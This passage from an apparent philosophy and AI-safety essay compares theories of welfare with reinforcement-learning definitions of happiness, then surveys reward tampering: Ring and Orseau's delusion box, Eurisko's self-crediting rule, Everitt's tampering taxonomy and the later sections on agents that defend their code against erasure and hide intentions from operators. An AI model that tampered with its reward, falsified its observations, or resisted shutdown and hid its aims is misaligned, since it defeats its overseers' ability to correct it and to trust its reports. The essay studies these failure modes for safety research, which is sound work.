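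A desire theorist might reply that people should change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent with one another. Using the machine would break this rule because it replaces a person's desires wholesale. Forrester finds this reply inadequate for several reasons. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, yet there is nothing wrong with growing up. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. The rule also concerns only whether to enter the machine, so it doesn't imply that a life spent under the machine's influence from the start contains less welfare.

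Other desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Heathwood calls such ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of this literature, since philosophers invoke them against any objection. They do not solve this problem, because a fully informed person can still change their intrinsic desires. Sumner's autonomy requirement does better, since desires installed by a surgeon are not obviously the person's own. But someone who fully understands the machine might still freely ask to use it.

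Forrester's own solution gives satisfied desires more weight the more *fitting* they are. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief when it is true. Forrester holds that a desire likewise represents its object as good and is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. A person who leaves the machine wanting every injustice in the world to happen has many satisfied desires, but most of them are unfitting and add little to that person's welfare.

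Moore's view already contains a demand of this kind, separate from the condition that the object be real, because admiring real cruelty involves no false belief but is still an error of taste. So does the objective hedonism that Fanciullo describes, on which an enjoyment contributes more to welfare if its object is worth enjoying.

How much these views protect against a maximiser depends on the same arithmetic as before. Suppose a person has five satisfied desires, each with a strength of 2 and a fittingness of 0.9, for a total of 9. The machine replaces them with fifty, each with a strength of 2 and a fittingness of only 0.05, for a total of 5, which is lower, as Forrester wants. But if the machine also triples the strength of each desire, the total rises to 15. Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still add something to welfare, and a maximiser can multiply that contribution.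 On Moore's view, a stronger love of cruelty is no improvement and probably makes matters worse, but most of what happens in the world is neither cruel nor fine. If delight in the number of pebbles on a beach has even a little value, a maximiser could still produce a great deal of it.

Anyone who adopts such a demand must also say which objects are worthy. Feldman has some sympathy for discounting pleasure in base or malicious things, but he does not adopt the idea because he suspects its supporters are projecting their own tastes onto other people. Forrester tries to address this kind of worry by letting the standard differ between individuals, as dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. But the standard can't depend only on what the individual wants, because the machine would then change the standard along with the desires.

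## A definition of happiness for learning agents, and how false belief maximises it

The desire machine satisfies people by changing what they want. A learning agent can get a similar effect by changing what it expects, if we measure its happiness in the way that Daswani and Leike proposed in 2015. They wanted a definition of happiness for reinforcement-learning agents, and deliberately left aside whether such agents consciously experience anything. Nobody could ask these agents how happy they were, so Daswani and Leike began with four conditions that a good definition should meet:

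- Scaling: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, should make no difference to happiness.
- Subjectivity: happiness should depend only on information available to the agent, and so not on the true environment.
- Commensurability: it should be possible to compare the happiness of different agents.
- Agreement: the definition should match experimental data about human happiness.

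Any definition of happiness that meets the subjectivity requirement is a mental-state theory. Happiness may depend on the appearance X and on what the agent has concluded from it, but not on the state of the world S. For this reason, Daswani and Leike reject the part of an earlier definition of joy that gave more weight to objectively improbable events.

Scaling rules out equating happiness with reward. If an agent received an extra 100 points at every step whatever it did, its total reward would soar, but the same actions would still be best. Daswani and Leike therefore identify reward with pleasure, and define happiness at step t as

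rₜ + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here V̂ is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, h is the history before the step and h′ is the history after it. Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning algorithms use it to correct V̂. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the agent expected.

Under this definition, happiness is the sum of two components. The "payout" is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. The "good news" is the change in the agent's estimate of its future reward, multiplied by γ. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before the intercom announces that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink gives her an unexpected reward of 2, and the announcement cuts her estimate of her future reward from 50 to 10. With γ = 0.9, the payout is 2 and the good news is 0.9 ×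 (10 − 50) = −36, so her happiness is −34. But if Mary is afraid of flying and expected a crash all along, her estimate was already 10, so the announcement doesn't change it and her happiness is +2.

The frightened Mary benefits from what Daswani and Leike call pessimism, which means expecting less than the environment offers. The other source of happiness is luck, when a chance event turns out better than its true average.

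### Lower expectations and greater happiness

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, with γ = 0.9, and never revises its estimate of its discounted future reward. The correct estimate is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

| Fixed estimate | Reward + discounted new estimate − old estimate | Happiness at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 + 4.5 − 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 − 0.9 + 1 | 0.6 |
| −10 | 0.5 − 9 + 10 | 1.5 |
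| −1,000 | 0.5 − 900 + 1,000 | 100.5 |

The agent receives the same rewards in every row. Its happiness is 0.5 minus a tenth of its estimate, so happiness rises without limit as the estimate falls. Daswani and Leike's general rule is that an agent is happy at every step if its estimate stays below the value of receiving the lowest possible reward for ever. If no reward can be negative, an estimate of −1 is low enough, even though no possible future has a value that low.

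Daswani and Leike don't recommend this. They write that such an agent "would not actually take any sensible actions", since it expects the same future whatever it does. They also describe an agent whose pessimism makes it less happy. It can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or move, for a reward of −1, to a place where it receives 2 at every step. With γ = 0.5, the true value of moving is 1, compared with 0 for staying. If the agent's estimate for moving is slightly below 0, it stays and its happiness is 0 forever. If its estimate is slightly above 0, which is still too low, it moves. It then has one unhappy step, at about −1, followed by many happy ones until its expectations become accurate.

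But pessimism does this damage only when it changes how the agent ranks its options. Suppose engineers train an agent until its estimates are accurate, switch off learning, and then lower the estimated value of every action by 100. The best action still has the highest estimate, so the agent behaves exactly as well as before, but its happiness is 10 points higher at every step.

Daswani and Leike point out that an agent which explicitly maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner. They suggest holding the learning algorithm fixed instead and asking which environment would make it happy. If the agent begins each step with the estimate it had at the end of the last one, the intermediate estimates cancel in the discounted sum of its happiness, leaving its total discounted reward minus its first estimate. (For the agent with an estimate of −1, this is 5 + 1 = 6, which is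 also the discounted sum of a happiness of 0.6 at every step forever.) With the first estimate fixed, the happiest agent is the one that receives the most reward, so the office robot that covers its lens would be 5.61 points happier than the one that cleans.

### Replacing the estimate with the true value

An obvious reality condition for this measure is to replace the agent's estimate with the true value of its future. This violates the subjectivity condition, but it corrects the result for the agent whose estimate is −10, lowering its happiness from 1.5 to 0.

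Unfortunately, the expected happiness of every other agent also becomes zero. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows the world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever its policy and history. The true value before a step is, by definition, the expected reward plus the discounted value expected afterwards, so expected happiness, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

An agent that receives the maximum reward of 1 forever has a true value of 10, so its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. One that receives −1 forever has a true value of −10, so its happiness is −1 − 9 + 10 = 0. If a fair coin decides at each step whether the reward is 1 or 0, the agent's happiness is +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, which averages 0. When happiness is measured against the true value, an agent can no longer gain it from pessimism, only from luck, which averages out. The reality condition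 therefore fails to repair the measure, because average happiness is 0 whether the agent's rewards are high or low.

The other forms of reality condition do little better. With a bonus of 2 for an accurate estimate, every informed agent averages a happiness of 2, whatever its rewards. The agent with a constant reward of 0.5 can still exceed that by holding its estimate below −15. A strict requirement gives deluded agents 0, but informed agents also average 0.

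Taking the value of the *best* policy as the truth makes matters worse. Daswani and Leike show that an agent's expected happiness is then at most zero. Suppose an agent could get 1 point at every step, but a tenth of the time it tries something else and gets nothing. If it knows that the best policy is worth 10, its average happiness is 0.9 + 9 − 10 = −0.1.

Moore thought that true belief makes an enjoyment more valuable. On Daswani and Leike's definition, true belief leaves no happiness to enhance, because happiness consists in doing better than expected. They count this in the definition's favour because it fits the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. The definition may describe moods well, but it is hard to accept as a theory of welfare, because it implies that someone who has fully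 adjusted to a terrible life is doing no worse than someone who has fully adjusted to a wonderful one.

### Happiness ratings from a smartphone game

Daswani and Leike tested the definition on human data from a smartphone experiment that Robb Rutledge and colleagues had run with 18,420 participants. In each of 30 trials, players chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Daswani and Leike left out 762 players whose ratings never varied, and assumed that the rest expected future trials to yield the average of their past outcomes.

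The definition's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with players' ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's own model and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is just accumulated reward. Weighting losses more than gains raised the definition's correlation to 0.60. Daswani and Leike call the analysis inconclusive. The average trial was worth only 5.5 points, while a single trial could bring a gain or loss of up to 220, so doing better than expected and winning points were nearly the same thing. The game also showed players the odds, so it provides little evidence about people whose expectations stay badly wrong, for whom the definition gives its strangest results.

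### Which theories of welfare apply to AI systems

More recent work on the welfare of AI systems is mostly about language models. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which theories of welfare could apply to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. These agents probably have no welfare in the hedonist sense if sensory pleasure is a conscious feeling, but they may have some if pleasure is an attitude, as Feldman holds. Theories based on desires or objective goods could more easily apply to them, since a desire might be satisfied without anyone feeling anything. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records this argument but also quotes respondents who think welfare requires consciousness.

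Whether a system feels anything is a separate question from how high it scores on a measure of welfare. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a simple network whose training adjusts its weights after each reward. The reward comes after the network has processed its input and makes no difference to that processing, so Butlin concludes that the reward doesn't give the network a good or bad experience of the input. The same reasoning applies to a temporal difference error that only adjusts the weights.

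Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems have experiences, and looks for a formula for how good those experiences are. Total reward and total temporal difference error are natural candidates, but Thomas shows that a programmer can inflate either without changing what the system does, by adding a constant to every reward and having the program subtract it whenever it uses the reward. It would be odd if this made the system feel better, because it only changes the notation, just as the same eight binary digits can be read as 164 from one end and 37 from the other.

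Some measures resist this trick, such as the amount of information that an agent's perceptions carry about its actions, which stays the same however the programmer writes the numbers down. But an agent fleeing from danger could score highly on this measure, and Thomas doesn't claim to have found a satisfactory formula. Thomas's measures of experience also depend only on the agent's perceptions, memory and actions, so even a measure that resists relabelling can rise because someone has altered what the agent perceives.

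### Raising an AI system's welfare score

Other researchers measure "functional" welfare, meaning how far a system behaves as though things were going well or badly for it, which avoids the question of whether it feels anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) measures functional welfare by what models choose, what they report about themselves and how positive their replies are. According to Fortune (2026), the study covered 56 models.

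The researchers also created "euphorics", inputs designed to raise these measures. Some are images that they adjusted, pixel by pixel, until a model preferred them to the alternatives. The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. Although the researchers optimised the images only for the models' choices, the models' reports about themselves also became more positive. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect a single underlying property, and presents euphorics as a practical way to make AI systems happier.

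If that interpretation is right, a euphoric improves the model's functional state and not just its reports, much as the experience machine gives people real pleasure. But the kittens aren't there, and the model's work is as tedious as before. In Moore's terms, the model's descriptions contain an error of judgement. A functional measure without a reality condition doesn't lower the model's score for that error.

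Language models also have internal states that resemble Daswani and Leike's value estimate. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a pattern of internal activity that works like an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. When they pushed this activity in the negative direction, the model described itself more negatively, refused more requests and kept going back over its reasoning.

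If we used such an estimate as a measure of welfare, false optimism would raise measured welfare, whereas false pessimism raises happiness as Daswani and Leike define it. A reality condition would also work better with this measure. An informed agent that receives 1 at every step would score 10, and one that receives nothing would score 0. The robot with the covered lens would still score well, since its high estimate is correct.

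False optimism is easy to produce. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) located a similar estimate in a small language model, Qwen3-8B. When they raised it artificially, the model became less likely to correct itself and wrote shorter programs with fewer explanatory comments. They then trained copies of the model to pick a favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. When asked to use that word in naming parts of a computer program, the copies also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. The word apparently made them more confident about the task, although it was irrelevant to it.

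Developers can alter a model's reports just as easily. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, argue that ordinary training decisions can "manufacture or suppress" evidence of welfare. They describe a model that, after developers trained it on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious, changed its expressed preferences on 20 matters the training had not mentioned, including being shut down. They add that nothing exposes a faulty welfare test in the way that injuries eventually expose a faulty safety test. They take no position on whether AI systems have inner states that matter morally.

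Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply that functional welfare can be tested by whether it predicts behaviour. The model Gemma 3 27B broke rules or gave up in 65 per cent of trials after they rejected its answers seven times, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. To test whether training changes more than a model's tone, they gave the original and retrained models exactly the same conversation to continue. A version trained to have a joyful character not only sounded less frustrated but also showed less internal activity associated with frustration and misbehaved less often.

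However, the joyful version caught only 24.5 per cent of the errors researchers had planted in solutions, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original. Another version learned from its own correct solutions, told in a calm tone, and from practice at finding and fixing mistakes. Its frustration in response to rejection also rose less than the original's, and it became slightly better at repairing faulty reasoning. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate functional welfare instead of maximising it, and make sure a model can still judge accurately how well it is doing.

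## The delusion box and the kinds of reward tampering

Researchers made the euphoric images and showed them to the models. An agent that could reach its own camera, or the circuit that delivers its reward, might do much the same for itself. Experimenters first gave animals this kind of control in the 1950s.

### Rats with electrodes and a rule that took the credit

The psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain, released the rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*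 (1954). According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays suggested that the tip of the first electrode was in or near the septal area, but nobody definitively established its location. Rats work tirelessly for such stimulation and, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*, choose it over food and water.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy traces the word "wirehead" to these experiments. The current gave the rats the reward without food or any illusion of eating.

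Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, describes something similar in Eurisko, a computer program that searched for useful concepts and rules of thumb in fields as different as number theory and naval fleet design. Eurisko gave each rule a rating called Worth and could rewrite its own rules. One of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat's team couldn't see why the rule was rated so highly until they watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have got round any ordinary safeguard, so the team eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

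Yampolskiy also quotes Lenat as saying that on some nights Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Here the program changed the standard itself, whereas H59 had falsified a record that the ratings depended on.

### An agent that can rewrite its observations

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this kind of behaviour in the abstract. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but because such an agent is assumed to have unlimited computing power, its behaviour can't be explained by a lack of it and so shows what the agent's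 goal gives it reason to do.

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. It is a function d that maps observations to observations, so when the environment sends oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). The agent chooses d, because each of its actions combines a program for the box with an ordinary action in the world. At the start, the box passes observations on unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that the box can alter them.

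Suppose the agent seeks reward, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent thinks there is a probability p that the box exists. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1 and the box does exist, it gets 1 at every step, so this plan is worth at least p per step. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box, in a world that has one. In a world without a box it can't get more than 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

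p·r̄ + (1 − p)·1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄)

Using the box is better whenever p > 1 − p(1 − r̄), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄).

| Expected reward without the box, r̄ | Ring and Orseau's threshold, 1/(2 − r̄) | Threshold if honest work earns r̄ in either world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

An agent that already does well needs to be surer that the box exists before it gives up honest work. But the formula only gives a point by which the agent will *certainly* have switched, because it assumes the best case for honest work, that it would earn the maximum if there were no box. The last column instead assumes that honest work earns r̄ whether or not there is a box, and still assumes that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. If the agent loses no reward by trying, any chance that the box exists is enough to make it try.

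The argument is even simpler once the agent is certain that it can manipulate its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, assume that manipulation is always possible and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields an average of at most r, which is less than 1. An agent with discount factor γ that always manipulates gets 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it does one step of honest work first, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so it loses at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.9, the totals are 10 and at most 9.9. This holds for every γ below 1, so a more patient agent will not behave any better.

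The assumption that honest work always earns less than the maximum reward is important. The office robot receives −1 for each mess in view, so its maximum reward is 0, which it also gets when the floor is clean. Once the floor is clean, covering the lens gains the robot nothing unless people keep making new messes.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built simplified versions of these agents that move around a small grid. In one demonstration, an agent was looking for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile would alter its sensors so that every later reward was about 10¹⁶. The agent kept looking for the first tile only because the second was beyond the six steps it could plan ahead. Once the second tile came within that range, the agent went straight there. Every action then brought the same enormous reward, so the agent had no reason to do anything useful.

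### Agents with other aims

Agents that don't seek reward can also use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a score of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It can score only once, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal takes 2 steps, while really reaching the goal takes 5. Faking the observations is then worth at least p/4, and doing the work is worth at most 1/32, so the agent will use the box if p is above 1/8. A harder task makes the box more attractive to this agent, because the threshold falls as the work gets longer, reaching 1/256 if the work takes 10 steps.

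The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly −log₂(q) errors in learning to predict an environment it initially gave probability q. Suppose it gave a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the exact world it is in, and a total of 2⁻¹⁰ to all the worlds that contain a delusion box. It will make about 10 errors before it is convinced that a box exists, but about 100 before it can predict the world. It therefore finds the box first, programs it to show the same thing forever, and never makes another error.

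The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite goal. It does best when it observes things it considered improbable, because these rule out many of the worlds it might have been in. A box it programmed itself can't surprise it. In the example, watching the box's output can at most confirm that the world contains a box, which lowers the probability of the agent's history to 2⁻¹⁰. Exploring can lower that probability towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent may still use the box occasionally, but not constantly. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that acts with full knowledge of its environment, and expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

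Their conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for artificial general intelligence seems too optimistic. In another of Aslanides's demonstrations, two knowledge-seeking agents that preferred improbable observations began next to a tile that produced random noise. They stopped exploring and kept watching the noise. A third agent, which valued observations only for changing its beliefs about the environment, explored normally. The noise was real, so a rule against delusion would not have helped the first two agents. Even a knowledge-seeking agent that avoids this trap would be poor at cleaning an office, because it would learn about the dirt but have no reason to remove it.

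### Accurate beliefs about a dirty floor

The agents that do use the box don't all lose the same amount of information about the world. A reward-seeker's observation consists of a reward and everything else it perceives, and the box can change the reward without changing the rest. A reward-seeking robot could watch the dirt pile up in perfect detail and receive a reward of 1 throughout. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, but point out that the agent, unlike a human user, keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world.

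The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have no separate reward to alter, so they can inflate their scores only by replacing their observations, which leaves them unable to see their real environment. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a clean floor would have to feed itself an image of one.

Because of this difference, Moore's penalty for false belief can deter the goal-seeker but not the reward-seeker. Suppose that designers could somehow detect false beliefs and subtract 0.6 for every step on which the robot was wrong about the floor. Honest work earns 0.5 per step. A goal-seeking robot that believed its own fake picture would get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it would do better to work. The reward-seeker has no false beliefs, so it still gets 1 and still uses the box.

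Even the goal-seeker may avoid the penalty, since it might remember that it programmed the box. It would then not know what state the floor was in, but it would have no false belief about it, so it would be more like Moore's poet than his madman.

Only a condition on the object of its reward can stop the reward-seeker, such as a rule that the reward counts only if the floor really is clean. Moore's view attaches a condition like this to its bonus for true belief, but not to its penalty for false belief. With the figures used earlier for the landscape, a robot that knows the floor is dirty would lose none of the 4 points for false belief, but it would also gain none of the 20 for true belief in a real object. Missing that bonus could make cleaning the floor the better choice, but whoever awards the bonus has to be able to check the floor.

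### Why a reward-seeker might care only about survival

Nothing in the environment can damage the agents discussed so far. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because it believes that it acts on the environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box can behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code.

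The argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0. The agent knows how its environment works and still receives accurate information about the world alongside its falsified reward. It sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact and receives 0 after becoming the simpleton, so its total reward is the number of steps for which it survives.

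Suppose someone will erase the robot's program after 20 steps unless it barricades the door. The delusion box supplies a reward of 1 at each step whatever the robot's arms are doing, so over 100 steps the robot gets 100 points if it builds the barricade and 20 if it doesn't. It loses no reward while building, whereas a robot that earned its reward by cleaning would lose some by spending time on the door. The delusion box frees the robot from other work, so it can spend all its effort on protecting itself.

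This result would fail if the code could also change into another program that kept the reward at 1, because the agent would have no reason to avoid the change. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Still, most accidental changes to an agent's code would probably leave it less able to maintain its reward.

A goal-seeker or prediction-seeker that uses the box can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to survive, but it scores only by learning. A pure survival agent may stop learning. If an action once erased its code for a single step, the agent may never try it again, and so never discover that the action has become harmless.

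*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument without the delusion box. A reward-maximiser that expects to be able to tamper with its reward later has reason to stay switched on until then. It also has reason to hide its intentions, because its operators would stop it if they noticed. Like Ring and Orseau's result, the argument concerns agents that maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

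### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) classifies tampering by the part of the reward process the agent interferes with. The reward function is usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. An agent can interfere with the program or with the information.

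An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of the conditions under which the users expected the function to match the intended reward. It might rewrite the code or overwrite the result. It might also interfere with the feedback that people use to train or correct the function. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update that makes the function always return the maximum reward.

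An agent tampers with the inputs if it changes how the information relates to the facts that matter for the task, by more than the designers intended. A self-driving car does this if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Some change is acceptable, since a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. By mistake, the reward function starts with the opposite values, +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Visiting a tile that represents the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. Suppose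 one diamond and two rocks are within reach.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both values to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1. Avoiding the user is also tampering, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged, because the designers were relying on the agent not to walk around the user. So to identify tampering, we have to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what its designers were assuming, as well as how the agent moves.

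In the version with input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent wherever it goes. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, even if there are no real diamonds there.

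Everitt and colleagues equate input tampering with the delusion box problem. This fits the goal-seeker well, because its goal function stays the same and the box feeds it false observations. It fits the reward-seeker less well, because the reward-seeker can use the box to overwrite a reward that the environment has already calculated, which is reward function tampering by Everitt and colleagues' own definition. Hibbard (2013) makes the same distinction in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He considers the box a precise analogue of Olds and Milner's experiment for reward-seekers, but only a natural extension of the idea for agents without a reward signal.

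### Diagrams that show where an incentive could arise

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has reason to tamper. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else that matters. A solid arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

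An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so, and if doing so would increase its observed reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows that leads from a decision, through the thing in question, to a reward. The office robot's diagram contains the path

decision → cover on the lens → camera image → reward

so covering the lens could be an instrumental goal. The designers would prefer the robot to earn its reward through a different path, which runs from the decision to the dirt on the floor and only then to the image.

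The agent can't have the instrumental goal without such a path, but the path doesn't prove that it has the goal, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would have no reason to change it, though the diagram would still show the path.

If something affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose a ceiling camera determines the robot's reward, and the robot uses its own camera only to navigate. The robot has reason to keep its own lens clean and no reason to cover it, but it may have reason to cover the ceiling camera.

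Using two cameras can make tampering more attractive. If the robot's reward and its navigation depend on the same camera, covering the lens also blinds the robot, which may put it at a disadvantage later. With separate cameras, it can falsify its reward and still see where it is going.

### Exploiting a reward function without touching it

An agent can also get unintended reward without tampering. The household robot that cleans only the attic does so because its designers chose the wrong reward function.

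Exams offer familiar examples of each possibility. Yampolskiy lists several ways students try to get higher marks without learning more: copying from better students, bribing teachers and hacking into school computers to change their grades. Copying is like input tampering, because it gives an honest marker false information about what the student knows. Bribery changes how the teacher marks and hacking changes the mark itself, so both are like tampering with the reward function. If a student can pass by memorising last year's answers without understanding them, the exam is a bad test, but the student hasn't tampered with anything.

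The terms overlap a little. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of "gaming" a reward function, in which the agent feeds the function false inputs. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, in which the agent manipulates the measurement instead of exploiting an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. They separate the two problems because each needs a different remedy. A better reward function would get the household robot to clean the bedroom and the kitchen, but it would not help with a robot that can control the function's output.

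Some cases are hard to classify because the answer depends on what the designers assumed. Suppose that the office robot turns its camera towards a clean wall and leaves it there. If its designers meant it to look around, it hasn't changed the relation between room and image in a way they ruled out, so it is exploiting a badly chosen reward. But if they assumed that the camera would regularly face the floor, the robot has tampered with its inputs.

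Human feedback raises similar problems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that social media algorithms may influence users' emotions in ways that produce more "likes". Everitt and colleagues say that if this is true, and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content, today's systems already tamper with their reward process.

### How far the philosophical cases match

Input tampering resembles the experience machine, because the agent keeps its standard and satisfies it with a false picture of the world. Tampering with the reward function resembles the desire machine, because the agent can still see the world as it is while its standard changes to suit what is already there. Moore's two errors seem to divide the cases in the same way. Rewarding the agent for a fake picture that shows a diamond in the goal area is like an error of judgement, because the diamond would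 be valuable but isn't there. Altering the reward function to favour rocks is like an error of taste, because the rocks are there but aren't worth having.

However, an error of judgement requires someone to judge wrongly. Unlike people in Nozick's machine, who don't know that they are in it, an agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds may know what it has done. The observed reward is too high, but all the agent's beliefs may be true.

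The comparison with errors of taste is also too broad. The robot that cleans only the attic is rewarded by a poor standard, just like an agent that has altered its reward function to favour rocks, but the robot has not tampered with anything. Moore's distinction concerns what is wrong with the result, so it cannot separate tampering from other reward hacking, which differ in how the result came about.

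Olds and Milner's rats don't fit either machine. Everitt and colleagues classify them under tampering with the reward function, since the electrode increases reward directly. But the electrode doesn't show the rat imaginary food, and it doesn't make the rat content with whatever happens, as the desire machine would. Someone who had used the desire machine would presumably welcome even having its effects reversed, whereas the rat keeps pressing the lever and Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker defends its code.

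The desire machine changes the desires by which desire theorists assess a person's life. An agent that alters its reward function changes its observed reward, but the standard for judging the outcome is still what its designers want, which hasn't changed. In the grid world, setting both values to +1 brings an observed reward of 3, but the intended reward is still −1.

The comparison works best for deciding whether to make the change at all. *The Desire Machine* asks whether people should assess a change of desire by the desires they had before it or by those they have afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of doing so and evaluates the future with its *current* utility function. Hibbard gives a human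 example of the same reasoning. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now.

In the grid world, an agent that sets the values of rocks and diamonds to +1 and delivers everything gets 3 points by the new values. By the original values, +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, the same deliveries are worth only 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent could have had 2 by leaving the diamond where it was. An agent that decides by its current values therefore has no reason to step on the tiles that change them. Forrester objected that if we judged by earlier desires, we would all have kept our childhood ambitions. This agent has the same problem, since it will not visit the user to have its values corrected. It would then deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 by its current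 values.

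## Agent designs that tie reward to the state of the world

An agent that judges the future by its current values has no reason to rewrite them. But if it values seeing diamonds through its camera, it may still tape a picture of a diamond to the lens. Its designers need to make it value the diamonds themselves, even though it has access only to observations of them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that the agent should first infer the state of the world from its observations, and then score that inferred state instead of the observations.

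Hibbard thinks people already do this. He cares about his dogs, which he can't see at the moment. He can't hear them either, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film doesn't affect such judgements, because he knows the events in it are make-believe.

### Scoring the model

The agent first looks for the model q that best explains its history h, by maximising

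P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that the model q would produce the agent's observations in response to the agent's actions, and |q| is the model's length in bits. A model two bits longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the history h more than four times as probable.

The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states. It usually can't be certain which states the world has been in, so it takes an average over the possibilities z:

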